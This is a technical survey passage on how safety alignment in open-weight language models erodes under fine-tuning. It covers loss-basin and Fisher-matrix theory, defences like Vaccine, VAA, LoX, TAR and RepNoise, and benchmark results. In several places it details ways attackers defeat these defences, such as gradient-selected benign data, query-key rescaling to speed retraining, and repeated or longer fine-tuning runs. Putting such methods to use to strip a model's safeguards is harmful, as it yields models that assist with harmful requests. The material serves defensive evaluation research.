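The bound is far too loose. Adam, the most common optimiser, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. With 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, the longest step is about $10^{-5}\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx0.84$. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the Alpaca instructions at that learning rate moved the model by 3.14. The bound passes this distance at the fourth step. If the run took 800 steps, the final bound would be about 670, more than 200 times the measured distance.

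The same calculation for hidden representations gives no better result. A weight change $\Delta W$ shifts a layer's output by at most $\|\Delta W\|\,\|e'\|$, where $e'$ is the layer's input. If each step changes every layer's matrix by at most 0.001 and the inputs have norm 10, each vector can shift by 0.01 per step. For a prompt and answer with 100 tokens in a 32-layer model, the combined shift per step can reach $0.01\sqrt{3200}\approx0.57$. A radius of 10, the largest Huang and colleagues tried, would therefore cover 17 steps. Their fine-tuning ran for more than 1,500 steps, and training at that radius had already lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

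### Typical and worst-case directions

Step counting treats every direction as the worst one. Chen and colleagues moved a model's weights in the worst direction and in random ones, testing the model as they went. In random directions they found a basin, a region where test scores hardly change, and scores fell steeply beyond its edge. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 88% with no noise in its weights, 80% with noise of standard deviation 0.003 in every weight, and zero at 0.006. In the worst direction they found no basin, and every ability collapsed after a very small movement.

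Noise of 0.003 in each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 251. Chen and colleagues take this as the size of the basin and compare it with how far different kinds of training move the weights.

| Training | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench), learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| From the base model to Qwen2.5-7B's chat version | 25.98 |
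| From the chat version to its long-context version | 152.06 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled model | 358.99 |

All but the last distance are below 251, and Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. That conclusion is justified only for random directions. A random movement of length 251 in 7 billion dimensions typically goes 0.003 along any one chosen direction. If the harmful fine-tuning in the first row moved mostly along a single dangerous direction, its distance of 0.071 would take it about 24 times as far in that direction as the random noise typically goes.

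Their tests along real fine-tuning directions confirm that direction matters. The direction towards the long-context version, whose training data resembled the original data, behaved much like a random one, but the basin was narrower along the Alpaca direction. Along the direction from harmful data, the model quickly lost its safety but kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The basin for safety was also much narrower along the direction from training on insecure code than along the one from secure code, although the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide. A provider who checks only that a fine-tuned model is still capable would miss the loss of safety.

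Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers the worst direction. Let $\bar S(\theta)$ be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the weights. Then for any fine-tuned weights $\theta'$,

$$\bar S(\theta')\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta)\big)-\frac{\|\theta'-\theta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Unlike the one-step approximations in robust training, this is a true worst-case bound over a ball of weights.

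Its radius is very small, however. With $\sigma=0.003$ and a starting score of 0.9, the formula guarantees a score of 0.83 after a movement of 0.001 and 0.61 after 0.003. At 0.01, which Chen and colleagues list as the edge of the guaranteed region, it guarantees only 0.02, and every distance in the table is larger than 0.01. The guarantee also applies only to a fine-tuned model that runs with noise in its weights, which customers have no reason to add.

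A larger basin may still help in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with random noise in its weights, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 for a conventionally trained model. The noise-trained model also forgot less than one trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which uses worst-case weight changes. This hints that training against the worst case can be too pessimistic, although the experiment measured loss on web text, not refusals.

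### How training can bend towards sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026) argues that even if only a few directions are dangerous, harmless fine-tuning that initially misses them can later turn towards them.

The argument uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter a model's answers. For harmful prompts $x$ and the aligned model $p_\theta$, it is

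$$F=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

If the aligned model already gives the ideal distribution of safe answers, a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ raises the alignment loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. Moving by 0.1 along an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue 100 raises the loss by about 0.5, compared with 0.00005 for an eigenvalue of 0.01. The sensitive subspace is the span of the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. $P$ denotes the projection onto this subspace, and $g$ denotes the gradient of the customer's loss.

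The theory applies when three properties hold together, which the paper calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions have eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$, and all the others add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: the customer's first gradient almost avoids the sensitive subspace, so $\|Pg\|\le\epsilon$.
- Curvature coupling: the gradient turns towards the subspace as training proceeds, with strength $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\|\ge\gamma$.

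Here $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the customer's loss. To see where it comes from, treat training as continuous movement downhill, $\dot\theta=-g(\theta)$, where time $t$ is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, $\ddot\theta=-\nabla g\,\dot\theta=\nabla g\,g$. The path therefore begins as

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3).$$

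Projecting onto the sensitive subspace nearly removes the term in $t$ but leaves the term in $t^2$. Measured in units that weight each direction by its sensitivity, the movement into the subspace is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. Substituting this into the formula for the loss gives

$$\Delta A\;\gtrsim\;\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Suppose the safety loss is $b^2/2$ and the customer's loss is $-a-0.2\,ab$. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient changes only $a$, so fine-tuning looks harmless. But once $a$ has grown, increasing $b$ also lowers the customer's loss. At time 1, $b$ is about 0.1 and the safety loss is about 0.005. At time 2, $b$ is about 0.4 and the safety loss is about 0.08, which is 16 times as large.

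### How much training time a radius buys

A provider can calculate an exit time for each of the two kinds of drift. Movement into the sensitive subspace reaches a radius $\rho$ at time $\rho/c$ if it grows as $ct$, and at time $\sqrt{2\rho/\gamma}$ if it grows as $\gamma t^2/2$. The table uses $c=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.02$ so that both exit times are 10 when $\rho=1$.

| Radius in the sensitive directions | Exit time, first gradient points into the subspace | Exit time, path bends into it |
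|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 16 | 160 | 40 |

Quadrupling the radius keeps four times as much training inside the ambiguity set when the first gradient already points into the subspace, but only twice as much when the path bends. A bending path isn't always more dangerous, since it takes longer to leave the set when the radius is small. But because a model becomes less useful as the radius grows, a large radius gives too little extra protection against a bending path to justify the loss.

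These exit times apply to a radius that limits movement in the sensitive directions. An ordinary ball limits movement in every direction, and the total distance still grows in proportion to time at first, so training might leave the ball long before it does much harm. A set that is narrow in the sensitive directions and wide in the others would waste less of the radius on harmless movement, if the provider can find the sensitive directions.

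None of this refutes a worst-case bound, which holds inside the ambiguity set whether training followed a straight or curved path. The theory is about how soon training leaves the set.

This counts against defences that check only the first gradient. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can also remove the sensitive component from every update, so the weights never move within the original subspace. Other directions can still become sensitive as the weights change, so the provider would have to recompute the subspace during training.

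### The evidence for the theory

The $t^4$ law is a local result, and the paper doesn't estimate how long it stays accurate. The law also assumes that the aligned model reproduces the ideal safe answers exactly. A real model doesn't, so fine-tuning may change its alignment loss in proportion to $t$ from the start. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the correction for that rotation also grows as $t^2$, and the result then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the correction.

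The proof also has a gap, because the quadratic formula for the loss leaves out terms of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$, which grow as $t^3$ along the path. At small $t$ these terms can be larger than $\gamma^2t^4/8$, so the lower bound may be negative where the approximation is most accurate. The $t^4$ growth can still hold if the first gradient has no first-order effect on the probabilities of safe answers, because the lower-order terms then vanish. But the size of the loss would also depend on how the log-probabilities curve along the path, which $\gamma$ doesn't measure.

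The experiments tested whether sensitivity is low-rank and whether movement into sensitive directions correlates with harm. They didn't measure the law itself, since they didn't plot safety loss against training time or compute $\gamma$, which would take too much computation according to the paper.

For the first test, the paper computes gradients on 100 safe answers, compresses the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and finds that a few eigenvalues dominate. Part of this result is automatic, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. For the second, it defines an overlap score,

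$$\mathrm{OS}=r^\top F\,r,\qquad r=R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W),$$

where $R$ is the random compression and $F$ is computed in the compressed space. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the ratings for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
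| School mathematics, 100 examples | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples with gradients like those of harmful data | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Explicitly harmful data | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score generally separated the damaging datasets from the others, but it failed on the selected Alpaca examples, which were among the most interesting cases because their text is harmless. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. The paper suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture. This is a serious limitation because many customers use LoRA.

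The score also uses the total weight change after fine-tuning, so a provider can't compute it from the customer's dataset alone. The LoRA column contradicts the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since the ratings for summaries and mathematics didn't rise.

One could test the law directly by saving many early checkpoints and plotting the increase in alignment loss against training time on log-log axes. A slope near 4 would support the theory, and a slope near 2 would mean that the first gradient already pointed into the sensitive subspace. The test should use the probabilities of safe answers, because the number of refusals can stay flat and then fall suddenly even when the loss grows smoothly.

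### A measured path

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's weights moved during fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on two harmful datasets and took each resulting weight change as a danger direction. Moving the original model's weights along either direction made it steadily less safe. They then fine-tuned the original model with LoRA on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a benign instruction dataset, and measured how far it had moved along these directions at each step.

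The model moved quickly early in training, with the movement growing from 0 to 6, while a safety score from a separate reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the model moved more slowly, but the safety score dropped below 1.

This looks different from drift that accelerates as $t^2$. The two may still be compatible, because directions from harmful fine-tuning may not match the leading directions of the Fisher matrix, and a falling learning rate could slow the movement. Still, the difference is a good reason not to extrapolate exit times from the theory alone. If early movement is usually this fast, a model covers most of its radius soon after training begins, and halving the number of steps would reduce the required radius by much less than half.

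The late collapse fits the idea of a basin, in which a model can shift a good deal before it fails abruptly. So a provider shouldn't take a stable refusal rate as evidence that the model is well inside the set. Measuring the shifts at regular checkpoints would give an earlier warning.

Wang and colleagues also use the danger directions to score individual training examples. They compute the weight change from one training step on each example, then subtract its alignment with the safe direction from its alignment with the dangerous one. A provider could use these scores to choose harder trial fine-tunings, but the scores cover only the first step and can miss later changes in the direction of training.

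A favourable first gradient may give little protection. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a lightly aligned Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. The model then gave unsafe answers to 54.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

### Damage close to the output

Some ambiguity sets cover only part of the network, so whether fine-tuning stays inside the set also depends on where it makes its harmful changes. Guo and colleagues locate these changes near the output. They argue that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of harmful requests largely intact but disturbs the late computation that turns it into a refusal.

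Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix, measured separately for each block of weights, by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but multiplied it by 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, it was multiplied by only 1.2 in that matrix. By the quadratic formula, the 11.2-fold increase means that a movement only 30% as long does the same damage. A sensitivity measured before release can therefore badly underestimate how fragile the model becomes during fine-tuning.

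Guo and colleagues also copied hidden vectors from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's vector restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin between the two models, but it had to restore nearly all of it, because that vector determines the token scores almost by itself. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying vectors there restored less, so the later layers, or their attention to other tokens that fine-tuning had changed, must have undone part of the effect.

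This is a problem for defences that perturb only some layers, such as the early-layer version of Vaccine that Liu and colleagues tested. Perturbing early layers can train the late layers to keep producing refusals when their inputs change, but it doesn't prepare the model for changes to the late layers' own weights.

The original Vaccine has a gap in the same place, since its attention shifts may not reproduce changes to the last MLP. Guo and colleagues found the sharpest increase in a matrix in that MLP, so a provider should add a shift after the MLP, at least when measuring the radius and evaluating the finished model.

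Restricting the customer to LoRA also helps, but less as the fine-tuning dataset grows. A Llama model aligned on 10,000 safety examples gave 59.6% unsafe answers after full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, compared with 11.0% after LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 67.6% and 31.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute LoRA's weaker protection at that scale to accumulated drift. If they are right, LoRA delays the model's exit from the safe region but doesn't prevent it.

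### Starting further from the edge

Training can also take longer to do damage if the model starts further inside the safe region. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do this without any further training. They subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the difference. They then push the aligned model further the same way:

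$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{aligned}}+\alpha\,P_k\,(W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}}),$$

where $P_k$ projects onto the leading $k$ directions. Their main experiments on Llama-2-7B use $k=6$ and $\alpha=1.25$.

Suppose safety training moved the model by 1 along one of these directions, and refusals fail once fine-tuning has reduced this to 0.5. LoX raises this to 2.25 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has to undo 1.75 instead of 0.5. That takes 3.5 times as long if the drift grows in proportion to time, but only about 1.9 times as long if it grows as $t^2$.

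LoX reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on Dolly from 52% to 7%, and after fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data from 63% to 9%. Accuracy on school mathematics was almost unchanged, at 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without. But an attack that trains the model to adopt an absolutely obedient identity still succeeded 42.3% of the time with LoX, compared with 84.3% without it.

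Perin and colleagues find that LoX moves the model out of a narrow valley into a flatter region. The method has no radius and no guarantee, but it takes so little compute that anyone proposing a robust training method should compare against it.

### The same model can leave at different speeds

Another weakness of exit times is that they depend on how the model is parameterized. Multiplying an attention layer's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant leaves the layer's output unchanged but alters how fast training moves the model.

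Take a single query weight $q$ and key weight $k$, whose product $s=qk$ is all that affects the output. If the loss has slope $e$ with respect to $s$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by about

$$\Delta s\approx-\eta\,e\,(q^2+k^2).$$

With $q=k=1$ the factor in brackets is 2. With $q=8$ and $k=1/8$ it is about 64, so the first step moves the same model 32 times as far. Adam is less sensitive to this rescaling because it adjusts for the size of each gradient. Its first step would change the product by roughly $\eta(q+k)$, which the rescaling makes about 4 times as large.

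Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that this can create or remove apparent resistance. They took two existing models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on text without hazardous biology, and fine-tuned both on questions about that subject with plain gradient descent.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions after 293 steps |
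|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% |
| Filtered | 58.5% |
| Filtered, queries multiplied by 8 and keys divided by 8 | 69.3% |

The filtered model seemed harder to retrain than the unfiltered one, but rescaling the filtered model removed the difference. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction raised the median number of steps it needed to reach 60% accuracy from 125 to 225, compared with 150 for the filtered model. Each setting had three runs. In a single run on a much smaller model that had unlearned a task, rescaling cut the time to relearn the task from 280 steps to 25.

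The experiments concern knowledge that training removed or never supplied, and none of the models had robust alignment. The mathematical point carries over to any claim that leaving a radius takes a minimum number of steps. Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the exit time from weights $\theta$. If a claimed minimum $B$ depends only on what the released model computes, it has to hold for every equivalent version $\theta_g$:

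$$B\;\le\;\inf_g\,\tau(\theta_g).$$

Query–key rescaling leaves every layer's output unchanged, so the robust value over a ball of hidden shifts stays the same, but the rescaling changes how long fine-tuning takes to leave that ball. If the ambiguity set is instead a ball around the weights, rescaling also changes the set itself, because the same distance then allows different changes in behaviour.

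A provider that hosts the fine-tuning controls the scaling, the optimiser and the learning rate, so exit times from its own trials can be meaningful. But anyone who downloads the weights can rescale them in seconds. Before claiming that a released model resists fine-tuning for some number of steps, a provider should try several scalings and optimisers, tune the learning rate for each, and report the shortest exit time it finds. That time is only an upper limit on the true minimum, since an attacker may find a faster way out of the set.

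## Testing the trained model under continued fine-tuning

Exit times from a provider's own trials can be too optimistic, so anyone judging a claimed defence has to fine-tune the finished model and watch how its safety changes. The table lists what such a test should include.

| What to do | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Train for several lengths, some far longer than the defence was built for | A defence that only postpones the damage |
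| Try several learning rates, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning | Resistance to one particular setting |
| Repeat each run with different random seeds and report the worst | A lucky result |
| Use benign data as well as harmful data | A model that resists harmful examples but loses its refusals on ordinary ones |
| Give an undefended model exactly the same training | Credit for surviving an attack that was weak anyway |
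| Measure capability alongside harmfulness | A model that seems safe because it no longer works |
| Log per-layer shifts and compare them with the trained radius | Credit or blame for a bound that didn't apply |

Testing a short training length requires a separate run rather than a checkpoint from a longer one. The learning rate usually rises at the start of a run and falls towards zero at the end, so the model at step 200 of a 3,000-step run differs from the model at the end of a 200-step run.

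*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the results of these tests can depend heavily on chance. Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, using the original papers' released models and code. The original RepNoise test always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated each run five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

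The TAR model was meant to have lost hazardous biological knowledge, and it scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, no better than guessing. The original paper reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. Over five repeats, however, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once.

If fine-tuning breaks a defence in 30% of runs, a single test run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while five runs have only a 17% chance. An attacker can also repeat the training, so the worst run matters more than the average. The TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks. Only two of them used LoRA, which broke the defence but had little effect on the average.

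Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 benign examples, after which it again answered many harmful questions. This result suggests that RepNoise hadn't removed the harmful information as intended. A test with harmful data alone would have missed this weakness.

The test prompts should not appear in the data used to train and attack the model. In the original RepNoise evaluation, 75.3% of the test items did. The format of the prompts can also matter. An early TAR model scored about 25% on a biology test in one format and above 45% in another.

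It also helps to measure harm in more than one way. In the small experiment reported in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the Vaccine model refused every harmful prompt before fine-tuning and only three in ten afterwards, but its harm score stayed at 26.

Tests of continued fine-tuning need a separate limit on how much capability the model can lose. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the training settings that made each model most harmful. Without such a limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B whose score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a damaged model is of little use to an attacker, so their main results include only runs that lose at most a tenth of the original score.

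### Comparing the shifts with the radius

For a defence based on a robust value, the tester should repeat the shift measurements from the calibration procedure at every checkpoint. VAA perturbs weights, so the tester should measure how far the weights have moved and compare that distance with the size of VAA's training perturbation.

| | The model still refuses | The model has become harmful |
|---|---|---|
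| Shifts within the radius | The result is consistent with the bound | Training missed the worst shifts, or the alignment loss doesn't track refusals |
| Shifts beyond the radius | Something other than the bound protected the model | The radius was too small for this run |

If the model becomes harmful after fine-tuning, the right fix depends on whether the representation shifts stayed within the radius used in training, which a harmfulness score alone can't show. If they did, the provider needs a better search for the worst shift or a better measure of safety. If they went beyond it, the provider needs a larger radius or a tighter limit on fine-tuning.

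### Fifteen defences and four loss templates

In *A Few Steps Further*, Itay Zloczower and colleagues examine what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They first sort fifteen defences into four templates by the loss each minimises. In the table, $\mathcal L$ is a training loss that covers both refusals and ordinary ability, $\mathcal L_c$ covers ordinary ability alone, and $\mathcal L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers.

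| Template | Training objective | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a bounded region | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal L(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\mathcal L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
| Remove harmful information | $\mathcal L(\theta)-\beta\mathcal L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulate an attack | $\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ are the weights after the simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, TAR, MLAC, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
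| Couple harm to damage | $\mathcal L(\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

In the first template, the perturbation $\delta$ can apply to hidden representations or to weights, and the maximum over $\delta$ is the kind of worst-case value that DRO minimises. The penalty $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes useful structure from the representations of harmful text. The coupling term makes the model's general ability worsen as it improves on harmful data, so that an attacker ends up with a useless model. CTRAP pursues the same aim by simulating an attack. KT-IPA combines two templates. LoX involves no training, so it belongs to its group only by analogy.

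Each template assumes limits on the attacker that nothing enforces after release. Zloczower and colleagues argue that enough further training will push the model past those limits. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a run might converge before leaving the protected region.

### What happened in 72 runs

To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and gave the undefended models the same training. Each run used LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples and lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through the data.

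The models' harmfulness and capability were measured at 21 checkpoints. Harmfulness is the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 unseen harmful prompts. StrongREJECT is an automated judge that grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The average rise was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. The next table shows other results at the highest learning rate.

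| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | From 0.013 to 0.393 | From 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | From 0.028 to 0.521 | From 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | From 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | From 0.425 to 0.378 |

The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because it includes even the smallest rise and the runs come from only 24 defended models, each fine-tuned three times on the same data. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1, it shows almost no benefit from the defences by the end of training.

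Vaccine clearly failed under this attack on Llama-2, which became much more harmful and also more capable. CTRAP didn't cause its intended collapse on Zephyr, where capability fell by only 7 points. VAA on Qwen3 is harder to judge because the model became more harmful but ended with too little capability to be of much use to an attacker.

The paper concludes that most of the defences delay the damage. The delay seems to have been short, because in most defended runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, when it also rose in the undefended model.

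### VAA on Zephyr

VAA on Zephyr is an exception, because harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But the defended model scored only 0.425 on capability at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Most of the test questions have four options, so guessing would probably score around 0.3. On that estimate, the defended model kept only about a third of the undefended model's advantage over guessing.

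Low capability can lower the StrongREJECT score, since a weak model gives less useful answers to harmful requests. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Vaccine version of Llama-2 started with a similar capability of 0.451 and still reached a harmfulness of 0.393. A better control would be a version of Zephyr without VAA, weakened by some other change to a capability of 0.425. If that model became harmful under the same fine-tuning, the loss of capability alone would not explain VAA's effect.

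A longer run would also help, because Zloczower and colleagues can't tell whether the protection would last beyond three passes. They didn't log shifts in hidden representations or distances between weights, so they also can't tell whether the model stayed inside the region that VAA protects, or whether leaving that region caused the failures in the other runs. Adding these measurements would take little extra work, since the experiment already generated 1,000 answers at every checkpoint.

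The study is also limited because each run used one seed and all runs used the same dataset, which contained only harmful examples. Vaccine and VAA were designed mainly for customers who mix a smaller share of harmful data into an ordinary task, which the study didn't test. The researchers chose the settings for four of the defences, including Vaccine and VAA, partly using the same capability questions that appear in the results. They didn't test any defences that remove harmful information.

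Li and colleagues warn that Vaccine is sensitive to the size of its perturbation and Booster to the size of its simulated step, and that poor settings can make either defence fail. A defence that fails at one setting may therefore work at another, so a fair test should tune the defence as carefully as the attack.

### Whether rankings survive a change of setting

A defence that outperforms others in one paper may not do so in another. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested several defences under full fine-tuning, mainly on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three fine-tuning datasets and three sets of test prompts.

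| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 54.7% |
| Vaccine | 64.4% |
| Booster | 57.0% |
| TAR | 87.3% |
| PATCHER, the paper's own method | 34.5% |

In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, which used LoRA, Vaccine was safer than ordinary alignment at every share of harmful data. Here it was less safe in eight of the nine combinations and equally safe in the other. The model, the data and the type of fine-tuning all changed, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the ranking.

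PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training also varies with the fine-tuning dataset. On one set of test prompts, attacks on the PATCHER model succeeded 18.2% of the time after fine-tuning on one dataset and 71.4% after fine-tuning on another, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training on the second dataset. PATCHER simulates a long harmful fine-tuning run, records the total weight change, and trains the model to stay safe when that change is added to its weights. It reuses one weight change for many training steps to keep the compute needed for the long simulation manageable.

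The paper justifies longer simulations with a bound on the relative error $\sigma$ of the defence's training gradient. The error compares that gradient with the exact gradient of the safety loss after a real attack. If the defence simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the attacker takes $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, with $T_{\text{train}}\le T_{\text{test}}$, then

$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

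Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the harmful and safe gradients change, and $G$ limits the ratio of their sizes. A longer simulation shrinks the term with $T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}}$. The term $M_-T_{\text{test}}$ remains and grows with the length of the attack, so the bound is weaker for longer attacks even when the simulation is as long as the attack.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 models and tried 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. Five of the models were published, defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one that used latent adversarial training. Every model's worst score on the StrongREJECT scale exceeded 0.74, even with a limit on how much capability the model could lose. One attack was the most damaging for 14 of the models, so using it alone would have understated the risk for the other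 seven.

They also applied seven defences to three models themselves. On the two Llama-3 models, T-Vaccine reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.4 to below 0.1, roughly the score from guessing among ten options. Malicious fine-tuning still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70. The original T-Vaccine paper reported accuracy above 90% on film reviews, a task too easy to reveal such a loss. T-Vaccine's default settings may not suit Llama-3, but a provider who used them would have had the same result.

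### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

A defence that only delays harm can still be useful when the provider limits how long training lasts. Suppose an undefended model becomes unacceptably harmful after 100 steps and a defended one after 300. If a fine-tuning service allows at most 200 steps, the defence prevents the harm. If the provider releases the weights, an attacker can train for all 300 steps, so the defence only adds 200 steps to the attack.

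In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, then searched again for the most damaging attack settings within those limits. Tuned Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration ended with harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

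A cap this low may be too strict for customers with longer tasks, such as the school mathematics in the Vaccine experiments. The provider has to count all the training a model receives, because several short jobs can add up to a long one. A hosted service can also screen the data, test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, and withdraw it later.

The way a test scores delay should depend on who controls the training. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply safety by capability at each checkpoint and integrate the product over the run:

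$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt .$$

Suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6, and the safety of each drops from 0.9 to 0.3 during a 500-step run. If one model's safety drops at step 400, its product of capability and safety averages 0.47 over the run. If the other's drops at step 50, its average is 0.22, although both models end with the same scores.

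This score shows a delay that a final measurement would miss. However, it is more important for a hosted service to know the worst result within the fine-tuning budget it permits, and for a provider releasing weights to know how harmful the model can become while still capable, because an attacker can stop training at that checkpoint.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's method does expose defences that sacrifice capability. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B had very high safety throughout the run but ranked last of eleven models because its capability was so low. The version with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 model. With 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to mean much. The undefended Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358.

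Thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They report that the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps in independent tests, although papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examines the theoretical limits of protecting models by slowing an attacker's training, and describes cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture as more promising.

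Delaying the damage can still help people who download a model and make it less safe by accident, because they aren't looking for the most harmful settings. In *TamperBench*, benign fine-tuning brought the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version defended with CRL, which uses contrastive training on hidden representations. Under malicious fine-tuning, both versions averaged 0.85.

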